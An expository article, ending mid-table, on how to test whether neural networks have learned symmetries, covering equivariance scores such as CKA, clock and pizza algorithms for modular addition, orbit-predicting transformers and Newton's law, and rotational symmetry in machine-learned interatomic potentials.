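If the layer is equivariant, then Y′ = g′Y. Since g′ is invertible, Y = g′⁻¹Y′. Each output therefore determines the other with no remaining uncertainty, so the score is 1. A score below 1 rules out equivariance, whatever g′ is.

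The researchers demonstrated this with two filters that detect edges in images. They used all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels and reduced the filters' outputs to a small number of distinct values. The Laplacian filter compares each pixel with its neighbours in every direction, and it scored 1 for all rotations. The Sobel-X filter responds only to changes in brightness from left to right. It scored 0.195 for quarter turns, because they turn left-to-right changes into up-and-down changes, which the filter can't detect. It scored 1 for a half turn, which turns a change from dark to light into one from light to dark, so the filter's output turns with the image and switches sign. A test that required the output to turn without switching sign would have reported a large error.

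An equivariant layer must have a mutual information score of 1, but a layer can also get that score without following a general rule. Suppose a layer gives each of the 16 patterns in the two-by-two grid its own random code number. Each code identifies its pattern, which determines the turned pattern and therefore the turned pattern's code, so the score is 1. But the only way to describe how the codes are related is with a lookup table of all 16 pairs.

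The test is also uninformative when a layer has so many possible outputs that every image produces a unique one, because even randomly mismatched pairs then appear to determine each other. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* therefore uses centered kernel alignment (CKA) for the continuous activations of real networks. The tester runs a set of images through the layer and makes a table of the inner products between all pairs of activations, then makes a second table for the transformed images. The tester centers both tables to remove the effect of the average activation, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the centered tables.

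If g′ is a rotation or reflection of the activations, it preserves inner products, so the tables match and CKA is 1. A lower value rules out exact equivariance of this kind but, as with mutual information, a value of 1 does not establish it. CKA can also be low when no information has been lost. When the researchers randomly relabelled the Laplacian filter's outputs, always giving equal outputs the same new label, CKA fell almost to the level of mismatched pairs. But when they reduced the resolution of one network's features, its equivariance error rose by 62 percent while CKA stayed at about 0.999.

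CKA nevertheless ranked four networks that process sets of points sensibly. The value of 1 − CKA was 0 for a network with built-in rotation symmetry, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained with augmentation, 0.042 for one trained without it and 0.46 for an untrained one. The local equivariance error, which requires an assumption about g′, ranked the untrained network most equivariant and the one with built-in symmetry least. The untrained network's output hardly depended on its input, the same problem that Kvinge and colleagues suspected in their untrained classifiers. Across six tasks, including image recognition and fluid flow, augmentation usually raised CKA in the final layer, but not in the task of adding colour to images.

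A high CKA is also compatible with separate rules for each orientation. Suppose a layer has four groups of units, each recognising digits in one orientation. Turning a digit by 90 degrees moves the activity from one group to the next. This reordering preserves all inner products, so CKA is 1 whether the four groups share their weights, as they can with built-in symmetry, or training produced four matching sets of weights independently.

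### Perfect answers from different algorithms

Small networks that do arithmetic show most clearly that correct answers don't reveal how they were computed. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), networks in many studies of this task arrange the numbers in a circle, as language models do with the months. However, when Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the task with 59 numbers in *The Clock and the Pizza*, only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy arranged them in a circle.

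The circular networks used two main algorithms. The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 2 is at 60 degrees and 4 is at 120, which add up to 180 degrees, the position of 6. The "pizza" algorithm, named for dividing the circle into slices that correspond to answers, finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 2 and 4, the midpoint is in the direction of 90 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 180. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

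For a circle in which neighbouring numbers are separated by the angle w, the algorithms give a possible answer c the following raw scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

With enough circles, both algorithms give the right answer for every pair of numbers, so their answers respect the symmetries of addition. Swapping a and b doesn't change the answer, and raising a by 1 raises it by 1. But when both a and c go up by 1, the clock algorithm's raw score stays the same, while the pizza algorithm's changes because a − b has changed.

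Zhong and colleagues also distinguish the algorithms by their gradient symmetricity. They calculate how the raw score changes with small changes in the network's representation of a, do the same for b, and take the cosine similarity of the two results. The pizza algorithm adds the representations, so changing either one has the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. For example, in the product 3 × 5, raising the 3 by 1 adds 5, while raising the 5 by 1 adds 3. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37 percent in a typical pizza network and 33.36 percent in a typical clock network. Both networks gave the same answer to a + b as to b + a, so swapping the inputs and comparing answers would not have distinguished them.

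Networks with freely adjustable attention weights tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. As attention was made stronger, the switch from pizza to clock was sharp, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes whether these are different algorithms. Across hundreds of trained networks, both architectures usually formed the disc of midpoints in their first layer after attention. One of the clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had published also formed it. Gradient symmetricity did not always distinguish the two architectures, although its distribution differed strongly between them.

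McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks implement the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network combines the circles to find the candidate they have in common. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Whether two networks share a computation therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Both the clock and the pizza use the structure of modular addition, so a network that uses a different algorithm isn't necessarily relying on surface correlations.

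### What interventions on activations add

Researchers studying the same kind of network can disagree about its algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) examined networks that combine permutations, or reorderings, of five items, and concluded that they store a matrix for each permutation and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues used the same setup and concluded that the networks instead sort permutations into subsets called cosets, such as all permutations that put item 1 in position 5. They argue that most of the earlier evidence fits both explanations.

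The researchers tested their explanation by changing parts of the networks and checking whether the results matched its predictions. One of the circuits they found determines whether a permutation is even or odd, that is, whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A unit in this circuit adds two inputs. The left permutation contributes 1 if it is even and −1 if it is odd, and the right permutation contributes −1 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. The sum is zero if both are even or both are odd, in which case the combined permutation is even. Otherwise the sum is 2 or −2. Reversing the signs of both inputs should therefore leave the circuit working, but reversing only one should make it fail. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the researchers reversed both signs throughout the network and fell to 0 when they reversed one.

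The explanation also made a more surprising prediction, that the networks should improve if their units output the absolute value of their sums. The units normally pass on positive sums but replace negative ones with zero, so a single unit can't distinguish −2 from 0. When the researchers switched to the absolute value without retraining, the networks' already tiny loss fell further. An explanation based on matrix multiplication does not predict this improvement.

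Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from their networks' representations of the numbers. The pizza network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as its formula predicts. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Similar experiments could test how a network handles rotation. A tester could switch off the units that matter most for upright 5s and measure accuracy on both upright and rotated 5s. If accuracy falls equally on both, the orientations rely on shared units. If it falls only on upright ones, they rely on separate units, though these may still apply the same weights. The tester could also use a fitted map M to replace the activation h(x) with Mh(x), then check whether the network responds as it would to gx. This would show whether later layers use the relationship M describes. The same approach works for other internal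 variables, such as the board state represented inside a network trained on Othello.

For the transformer that seems to subtract a landmark, the tester could shift only the landmark's position inside the attention layer. If the explanation is right, the network should respond as if all the other points had moved the opposite way. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* leaves such causal tests to future work. These tests are harder to make conclusive in larger systems because no tester can check every photograph or set of points, whereas Stander and colleagues could check all 14,400 pairs of permutations of five items.

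## Can a symmetry test tell Newton's law from other laws of force?

Under Newton's law of gravity, the sun pulls each planet straight towards itself, and the pull falls with the square of the distance, so a planet twice as far away is pulled a quarter as strongly. To check whether a network that predicts planetary motion has learned this law, a tester can stretch distances and times together, which can reveal almost everything about how the pull depends on distance. Rotating or reflecting the solar system gives no information about that dependence.

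### What rotation and reflection leave open

Suppose the sun is at the origin, a planet is at (d, 0), and the force on the planet depends only on its position. Let the force be (p, q), with p along the line to the sun and q sideways. Reflecting the scene across the horizontal axis leaves the planet where it is but changes the force to (p, −q). The same position must have the same force, so q = −q, and the sideways part is zero.

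A rotation about the sun can carry the planet to any other point at distance d. The force turns with it and keeps its strength. Every law with these symmetries therefore has the form

F(r) = f(|r|) r/|r|,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, |r| is its distance and f can be any function. Rotations and reflections never change the distance, so they put no condition on f. An inverse-square pull, an inverse-cube pull and a spring that pulls harder the further it stretches all pass the test.

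In a plane, rotational symmetry alone allows even more laws. A force that pushes every planet anticlockwise around the sun passes a rotation test, because the push is still anticlockwise after the scene is rotated. It fails a reflection test, because reflection makes the push clockwise. In three dimensions, rotational symmetry is enough to rule out a sideways force that depends only on position, because a half turn about the line from the sun to the planet leaves the planet in place but reverses any sideways force.

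*Scalars are universal* (2021) gives the general result that a vector output equivariant under rotations and reflections must be a sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that rotations and reflections don't change. If the force can also depend on the planet's velocity, then velocity is a second input vector, and a drag that slows the planet also passes the symmetry test. *A simple equivariant machine learning method for dynamics based on scalars* (2021) uses this result to build networks that can approximate any function with this symmetry, including both inverse-cube gravity and Newton's.

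### Stretching distances and times

Let the acceleration towards the sun be k|r|ⁿ, where the sun's mass fixes k. Take any path that obeys this law and multiply all its distances by L and all its times by T. Acceleration is distance divided by time squared, so accelerations on the new path are L/T² times the old ones. At the new distances, the law requires them to be Lⁿ times the old ones. The stretched path therefore obeys the same law only if L/T² = Lⁿ, which gives

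T = L^((1−n)/2).

The table shows the result for L = 4.

| Law of force | n | Force at 4 times the distance | Factor for times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-cube | −3 | 1/64 | 16 |
| Inverse-square | −2 | 1/16 | 8 |
| Same strength everywhere | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 1 | 4 | 1 |

By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbit's size, so a planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth takes eight years to go round it (8² = 4³). *When scale is surplus* (2021) shows how the law follows from the scaling symmetry. Under a constant force, a ball dropped from four times the height takes twice as long to land, and a test of video models with falling balls uses this factor of 2.

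If a central force has the inverse-square scaling symmetry for every scale factor L, then f(L|r|) = f(|r|)/L², so f must be a constant divided by the square of the distance. The test doesn't determine the constant, so a model whose gravity is twice as strong as it should be, or even repels the planets, would pass.

In the group sense of the word, each circle around the sun is one orbit under rotations and reflections, which leaves one answer to check for every possible distance. Scaling joins all the circles into a single orbit, so one correct answer settles the rest. (From here on, an orbit is the path of a planet.)

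The derivation assumes the sun's mass stays the same, but many orbit models receive only positions and have to infer the mass from the motion. Stretching distances by 4 and times by 16 gives another valid Newtonian path, around a sun with a quarter of the mass. A correct model should therefore pass with a time factor of 16 as well as 8. So should a model that assumes an inverse-cube law and infers the strength of the force from the path. The scaling test can distinguish the two laws only if something fixes the strength of the pull.

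### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and ignored the planets' pull on each other. They recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun.

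A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variance. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that nothing would move.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task. The task was to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, with 1 percent of the true forces as training data. The predicted forces were poor. They also fine-tuned the network to predict only the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems, and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They used symbolic regression, a search through combinations of simple mathematical operations, and repeated it on five samples of the predictions. None of the five formulas was Newton's, and no two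 were the same. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

where m₁ is one of the two masses. Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance at all. A simple method that compared each case with the two most similar training cases, using the true masses, positions and velocities, led to the correct law in all five samples. The data and the search were therefore good enough to find it.

All five formulas would pass a rotation and reflection test, because the search could use only the two masses and the distance. The three that omit distance would fail the scaling test. With the masses fixed, they describe a force of constant strength, under which times stretch by a factor of 2 instead of 8.

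The formulas describe the network after fine-tuning, and the best formula the search found can still match the network's predictions poorly. The formulas are strong evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence about how it originally predicted orbits.

### Equal states as a kind of symmetry

Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learning method's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions over others when many fit the data. They argue that a network that has learned a world model should favour functions that depend only on the state of that world.

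The test is simplest when the world has a limited number of states. The tester randomly labels each state 0 or 1, fine-tunes a copy of the network on a few labelled inputs and records its predictions for other inputs. Vafa and colleagues did this 100 times with new labels, using 100 examples each time. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's prediction for input x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The two scores are

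R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it treats inputs with different states differently. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. D-IB is a sensitivity control because it detects networks that predict the same label for every input.

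An invariance test is a special case of the R-IB idea, which applies to any inputs with equal states. In Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. No rotation connects these sequences, but a network that tracks the board should treat them alike. If the tester defines the state of a noughts and crosses board as "this board or any of its rotations and reflections", two inputs have equal states exactly when one of the eight board symmetries connects them.

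The inductive bias probe differs from an ordinary symmetry test because it measures what a network learns from a new task. A network could give equivalent inputs the same answer in its original task but different answers after learning a new one.

The states of a solar system are continuous, so Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with a method that had direct access to the masses, relative positions and velocities. After fine-tuning, the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

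### Positions on a line and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on two worlds with discrete states. In the first, which they call a lattice, an agent moves left or right along a line of up to five positions, or stays put. Moving right and then left leads to the same state as staying put twice. Every network's preferred next move was legal 100 percent of the time, but R-IB and D-IB scores, which were high with few positions, fell as the line got longer. With five positions, the transformer had an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68, while an LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each move, had 0.78 and 0.92.

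In Othello, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9 percent of the time, but its R-IB was 0.70 and its D-IB 0.62. The same architecture without any training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made the transformer no more likely to treat identical boards alike and less likely to separate different ones.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves, since different boards can allow the same moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 when different boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when their legal moves differed. The other four networks showed the same pattern, in Othello and on the line. The networks seem to keep the information needed to predict legal moves and neglect some of the rest.

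Training on games still helped with new tasks. When the transformer had to learn which player had more pieces on the board, its accuracy was 96 percent with this training and 75 percent without it. So a low score doesn't mean a network has learned nothing useful about the board. Across the networks, though, a combination of the two scores correlated with performance on three such tasks, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

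### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. A transformer starts with an unrelated random list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues tested the published network with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers, fitted to match a known quantity. The quality of the match, R², is 1 for a perfect match, but was only about 0.86 for the coordinates of the bins. The network's map of space was so rough that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud.

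In a simpler experiment with a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The shortfall followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplied the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divided it by about 2.2. Using fewer bins therefore improves the map but makes predictions coarser.

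Liu and colleagues avoided this compromise by giving transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and training them to minimise squared error. With this method, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much more robust. With the best noise level, they predicted orbits more accurately than networks with bins did at every amount of data tested.

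Even then, the networks represented forces only roughly. Changing the context length, the number of past positions a network can use, made the decisive difference. Newton's laws require only the last two positions, because the current position determines the force and the two together give the velocity. Liu and colleagues probed each network for the force on the planet and for the dimensions and orientation of its elliptical orbit.

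| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. Intermediate context lengths gave a gradual transition between the two. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately over many steps, which Liu and colleagues attribute to these networks' greater robustness to noise.

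The probes show which quantities a network represents, but not whether it uses them to make predictions. An R² of 0.9 also means that each network contained a good deal of information about the other description. The task was easier than the original one because every system had a single planet and the same solar mass, and Liu and colleagues used only one time interval.

A symmetry test wouldn't separate an ideal Newtonian network from an ideal Keplerian one. A rotated, reflected or stretched ellipse is still an ellipse, so a network that fits ellipses and times the motion correctly passes the same symmetry tests as a network that computes forces. A spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit would separate them, because its path is no longer a single ellipse.

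### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

A second reply questions Vafa and colleagues' method. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tested it on 50 sets of systems outside the training range. The forces recovered by a linear probe on the unmodified network had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After they fine-tuned the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. A probe applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so much of the computation of the force had happened in the network.

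Fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Their activations lost some information about the planet's speed and distance but kept information about mass. Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of our sun. This could help explain the poor force predictions in our own solar system. It doesn't explain the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned that network on stars of many different masses.

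Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave a formula with a 1/r² term plus a remainder that depended on distance and the star's mass. Internò and colleagues describe the formula as an approximation. It has the same exponent as Newton's law but not the same form, because Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses.

The two results are compatible, because a network can contain enough information to calculate the force and still not use it when learning a new task. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that a probe can find several descriptions of the state in the same network without showing which one the network uses.

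### Rotation and scaling tests on orbit models

Apparently no one has published a rotation or scaling test of the original transformer of Vafa and colleagues or the networks of Liu and colleagues. The closest rotation test is in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026), for which Christou, Kar and colleagues trained new transformers of similar size on 100,000 simulated systems with one planet each. The networks were given 32 positions and had to generate the next 128.

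One version predicted how the planet moves relative to its star. Shifting the whole system left its mean squared error at exactly 0.20 square AU, as this encoding guarantees. Rotating the system by 45 degrees raised the error to 0.28, and reflecting it raised the error to 1.34. In a larger experiment with twelve angles, the average error ranged from 0.07 to 0.38. An exactly equivariant network would have had the same error each time, so these networks had not fully learned either symmetry. Small departures may do little harm, as in some simulations of water, but the error after reflection was more than six times the original. Reflection, unlike rotation, reverses the direction in which a planet circles its star, so the error may have risen this much because the training data contained few planets going the other way.

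Christou and colleagues also added a component that proposes the planet's next movement and is equivariant under rotations and reflections. The average error over the twelve angles fell from 0.17 to 0.11, while a component of almost the same size without this symmetry gave 0.24. The rest of the network was not equivariant, and in the earlier experiment the error on reflected systems was still 1.71. Christou and colleagues note that the component doesn't build in an inverse-square law either.

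The same study also tests an invariance unrelated to geometry. Christou and colleagues added a second planet that exerted no force on the first, so the first planet's path should have stayed the same. The error of the network without the extra component rose from 0.66 to 5.04, about the same as the error from predicting that the planet would stop moving. The error of the network with the component rose from 0.62 to more than 4,000. The networks had been trained on only one planet at a time, so the test shows that they had not learned to treat planets separately, but it provides little evidence about their law of gravity.

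The closest thing to a scaling test is in *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which describes a different kind of model, trained on simulated positions and velocities. The researchers compared the frequencies in the model's internal representation with the sizes of the orbits. Kepler's third law requires frequency to vary as size to the power −1.5, and the fitted exponent was −1.4991. However, the simulated planets already followed Kepler's third law, so a model that only reproduced the frequency of each orbit would give the same result, whatever law it used to predict the next position.

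A more informative test would use orbits larger than those in training, because a model that accurately predicts both the original and the stretched orbit will pass automatically. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained with two past positions would suit this test, because every system had the same solar mass and two positions are too few to reveal the strength of the pull. Their training orbits had sizes from 0.5 to 2. A tester could take a planet at a distance of 2, move it to a distance of 8 and halve its speed. If the network has learned an inverse-square law that holds beyond its training range, eight steps of the new forecast should trace the same path as one step of the original forecast, enlarged four times.

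## Can a model fail a symmetry test and still be right about its domain?

If a symmetry holds and a model breaks it, at least one of the model's answers is wrong. But the error may be too small to matter, or the tester may have been wrong about the symmetry.

Interatomic potentials provide the best measurements of how much a broken symmetry matters. These models predict the energy of a collection of atoms and the force on each atom, and researchers use the forces to simulate how the atoms move. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) describes them as substitutes for quantum-mechanical equations that are known but take a great deal of computation to solve. Because the equations are known, their symmetries are too.

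### Symmetry and conservation laws

*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions an exact potential must satisfy. Its energy must stay the same when all the atoms shift, rotate or reflect together, and when two atoms of the same element swap places. The force on each atom must be the negative derivative of the energy with respect to that atom's position, so it points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest.

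Rotational symmetry keeps the angular momentum of an isolated system constant. Suppose all the atoms turn together by a small angle θ about some axis. The forces do work equal to the total torque τ times the angle, and the energy E falls by the same amount, so

τ = −dE/dθ.

If turning all the atoms together doesn't change the energy, the total torque is zero. Torque is the rate at which angular momentum changes, so the total angular momentum stays constant. Similarly, if shifting all the atoms together doesn't change the energy, the forces add up to zero and the total momentum stays constant. Both are cases of Noether's theorem, which links continuous symmetries to conservation laws. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* cites the theorem as a principle that has long guided physics.

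A potential that breaks rotational symmetry can therefore change the rotation of an isolated molecule. If the predicted energy varies with the molecule's orientation angle θ as cos θ times 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt), the torque reaches 1 meV per radian. Apart from its sign, this torque is the Lie derivative of the energy under rotation. Gruver and colleagues measured the same kind of derivative for image classifiers.

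The argument assumes that the forces derive from an energy. Some potentials predict forces directly instead, which makes them two to three times faster. Such forces can respect rotations and still violate conservation laws. For example, a force of constant strength c that pushed every planet anticlockwise around the sun would do work 2πrc on each lap of a circle of radius r, so the planet would keep gaining energy and angular momentum. No potential energy could account for this force, because the potential energy would have to be lower after every lap even though the planet was back where it started.

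Developers usually build in symmetry under shifts and swaps, but some leave rotations to data augmentation. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many copies of a structure augmentation would need for each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 Å (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). Rotations need about 20,000 copies, which is feasible for large datasets because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Shifts within a box 10 Å wide need about a million, and reorderings of 30 neighbouring atoms need about 10³². Inversion, which moves every atom to the opposite side of the centre, needs only one extra copy. A mirror reflection is an inversion followed by a half turn.

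### Water molecules with a preferred direction

In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) tested whether approximate rotational symmetry is good enough for simulations. They used PET, a transformer-based potential that Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti designed. PET has built-in symmetry under shifts and swaps but not under rotations. They trained it on 1,593 snapshots of bulk water and randomly reoriented each one on every pass through the data. They then compared the model with a version that averaged its predictions over 36 orientations, half of them mirrored.

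The most extreme test was a single water molecule in empty space, because the training data contained no isolated molecules. The simulation stayed stable for several nanoseconds, or millions of time steps, and conserved energy well. But the model's predicted forces produced a torque on the molecule even though nothing else was around. The torque was almost at right angles to the angular momentum, so it mainly turned the axis of rotation and barely changed the speed, as gravity does to a leaning spinning top. At room temperature, the molecule also slightly preferred some orientations, with free energy differences that were a fraction of the typical thermal energy of about 26 meV. Averaging over orientations greatly slowed the drift of the angular momentum and reduced the preference to the level of statistical noise.

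In a simulation of liquid water with 512 molecules, the model showed almost no preferred direction even without averaging. The spacing of the molecules and the rates at which they moved and turned were the same with and without averaging, within statistical error. In nine ice structures, averaging changed the forces by less than 1 meV/Å, on forces of around 1,000 meV/Å. Such structures can differ in energy by as little as 0.3 meV per molecule, but the asymmetry changed their relative energies by only about 0.02 meV.

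This model would fail a strict symmetry test, although its asymmetry noticeably affected only the lone molecule. The simulations of liquid water and ice may still have been inaccurate, because averaging doesn't remove errors that rotate with the input. Langer and colleagues also caution that testing can never rule out rare inputs on which such a model would be badly wrong. They suggest occasionally computing the averaged prediction during a simulation as a check. Another option is to rotate the atoms at random before each prediction, so that the errors don't always favour the same direction.

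### Why a score of zero can mean a small error

Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, compared 64 potentials using fourteen tests, which they call probes. The probes cover symmetry, the consistency of forces with energies, behaviour at thermal equilibrium, and smoothness. Each has an exact target, such as no change in energy when the atoms rotate, so the tester doesn't need any quantum-mechanical calculations for comparison. A model that deviates from the target by d receives the score

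S = exp(−d/λ),

where λ is a scale that Hänseroth and Dreßler chose for each probe. A perfect model scores 1, and a deviation equal to λ gives a score of 0.37.

The rotation probe used a cluster of 13 atoms for each of ten chemical elements, rotated in eight random ways. The score for each element, d/λ, is the average change in energy divided by 1 meV, plus the average error in the rotated forces divided by 1 meV/Å. These scores were then averaged across the ten elements.

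This scale is very strict. Errors of 0.1 meV and 0.1 meV/Å give a score of e⁻⁰·², or 0.82. A force error of 1 meV/Å would by itself lower the score to 0.37. Averaging changed the forces in ice by less than that. Errors of 5 meV and 5 meV/Å give e⁻¹⁰, which rounds to 0.000. Yet 5 meV is only about 0.4 meV per atom, and 5 meV/Å is less than a tenth of the lowest average force error, 55 meV/Å, among three potentials that Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned themselves. Errors of 500 meV and 500 meV/Å would also give 0.000, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the asymmetry is negligible or severe. Numerical rounding error lowers some scores too, because 50 of the 64 models used less precise 32-bit numbers.

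A tester can judge the size of the asymmetry by comparing it with the model's ordinary error. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* did this for a PET model trained on a wide range of materials and molecules. The median ratio of equivariance error to ordinary error was 10 percent for energies, 31 percent for directly predicted forces and 26 percent for stresses, which are forces per unit area inside a material. Since squared errors add up, a ratio of 31 percent means that roughly a tenth of the squared error came from breaking the symmetry, so most of the model's error would remain if the asymmetry disappeared.

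The researchers also refitted the model's last layer with a penalty for asymmetry. For the stresses, this could halve the equivariance error while reducing accuracy by less than 1 percent, so the asymmetry was largely separable from the rest of what the model had learned. Equivariance error can also rise while a model is learning. At the start of training, the model predicted values close to zero for one stress component on every input, which is trivially symmetric. That component's equivariance error grew once the model began to make real predictions.

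### Failing one test and passing another

The potentials that Hänseroth and Dreßler tested can fail on rotations but do well on consistency between forces and energies, or the reverse. To test consistency, they moved one atom along a bond and compared the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy. The table gives some of the potentials' scores.

| Potential | Rotation | Reflection | Forces match energy |
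|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (large) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.997 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| eSEN-sm-direct | 0.932 | Not applicable | 0.006 |
| ORB-v3 (direct) | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.208 |

PET-OAM-XL and a smaller PET model both scored 0.000 on rotation but above 0.8 on nine of the fourteen probes. By contrast, the forces predicted by the direct-force model eSEN-sm-direct rotated almost correctly with the atoms but were not the derivative of its energy. The rotation score therefore doesn't measure how well a model has learned physics as a whole.

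Combining the scores hides this pattern. PET-OAM-XL's fourteen scores average 0.75, but Hänseroth and Dreßler rank the models by the geometric mean, which is the fourteenth root of the scores' product. PET-OAM-XL's geometric mean is 0.11, mostly because of the rotation probe. They chose this method so that good results on other probes could not hide a single failure, and they also recommend reporting the probes separately.

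DPA-4-Pro respected rotations but not reflections, which is possible because no combination of rotations produces a reflection. Lysogorskiy and colleagues give the example of the triple product a·(b × c) of three vectors. Its size is the volume of the box the vectors span, and its sign depends on their handedness. For vectors of length 1 along the three axes, it is 1. Rotating the vectors leaves it at 1, but reversing all three changes it to −1. If a potential added this quantity to its energy, it would pass every rotation test but could give a molecule and its mirror image different energies.

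The reflection probe, which compares the predicted stress in a crystal with that in an inverted copy, is also strict about small errors. If the deviation was the same for all ten elements, a score of 0.035 means that each of the two stresses differed from their average by only about 0.3 percent. However, such an error always pushes in the same direction, and Hänseroth and Dreßler warn that it can slowly tilt the crystal's repeating cell in simulations where the cell can change shape. Averaging the stresses of the crystal and its inverted copy removes the error but doubles the computation.

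### When a small asymmetry changes the outcome

A small asymmetry can have a large effect when the system amplifies it. Bigi and colleagues simulated titanium with a large PET model, starting from a crystal structure that is unstable at low temperature. Symmetry makes all the forces in this structure cancel, so an exactly equivariant potential leaves the crystal unchanged. The PET model's slight asymmetry upset this balance, and the crystal settled into a very different structure. Averaging over rotations and inversions only delayed the change. When the simulation started from the stable structure, the crystal hardly deformed.

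The asymmetric model was arguably more realistic here, because real titanium would not stay in an unstable structure at low temperature either. Bigi and colleagues call the effect benign and possibly beneficial, but it could mislead a researcher who wanted to study the unstable structure, or a program that chooses its next calculation based on the crystal's symmetry. Bigi and colleagues also note that conventional programs for quantum-mechanical calculations break symmetries when they represent space as a grid, so a program can solve the right equations and still fail a strict symmetry test.

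The rotation probe also does not reliably predict whether a simulation will be stable. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a potential with built-in rotational symmetry on a layered material. It had the lowest force error of their three fine-tuned versions and still passed the rotation probe. But when they used it to simulate a related sulphur crystal at room temperature, the simulation heated up to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and soon broke down. Other probes had detected the problem, including one that checks whether the interaction among three atoms fades as one of them moves away.

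### Symmetries that the task doesn't have

A model can also fail a test because the symmetry doesn't hold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* distinguishes three ways in which a model's built-in symmetry can relate to its task. Wang and colleagues extend the distinction to individual inputs. The distinction applies equally well to symmetry tests, since they check any model for the behavior that a built-in symmetry would guarantee. Let x be an input that occurs in the domain, g a transformation and g′ the assumed change to the answer.

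| Kind of equivariance | Does gx occur in the domain? | Does the right answer change by g′? | Example: half turn, same label expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes | No | 6 |
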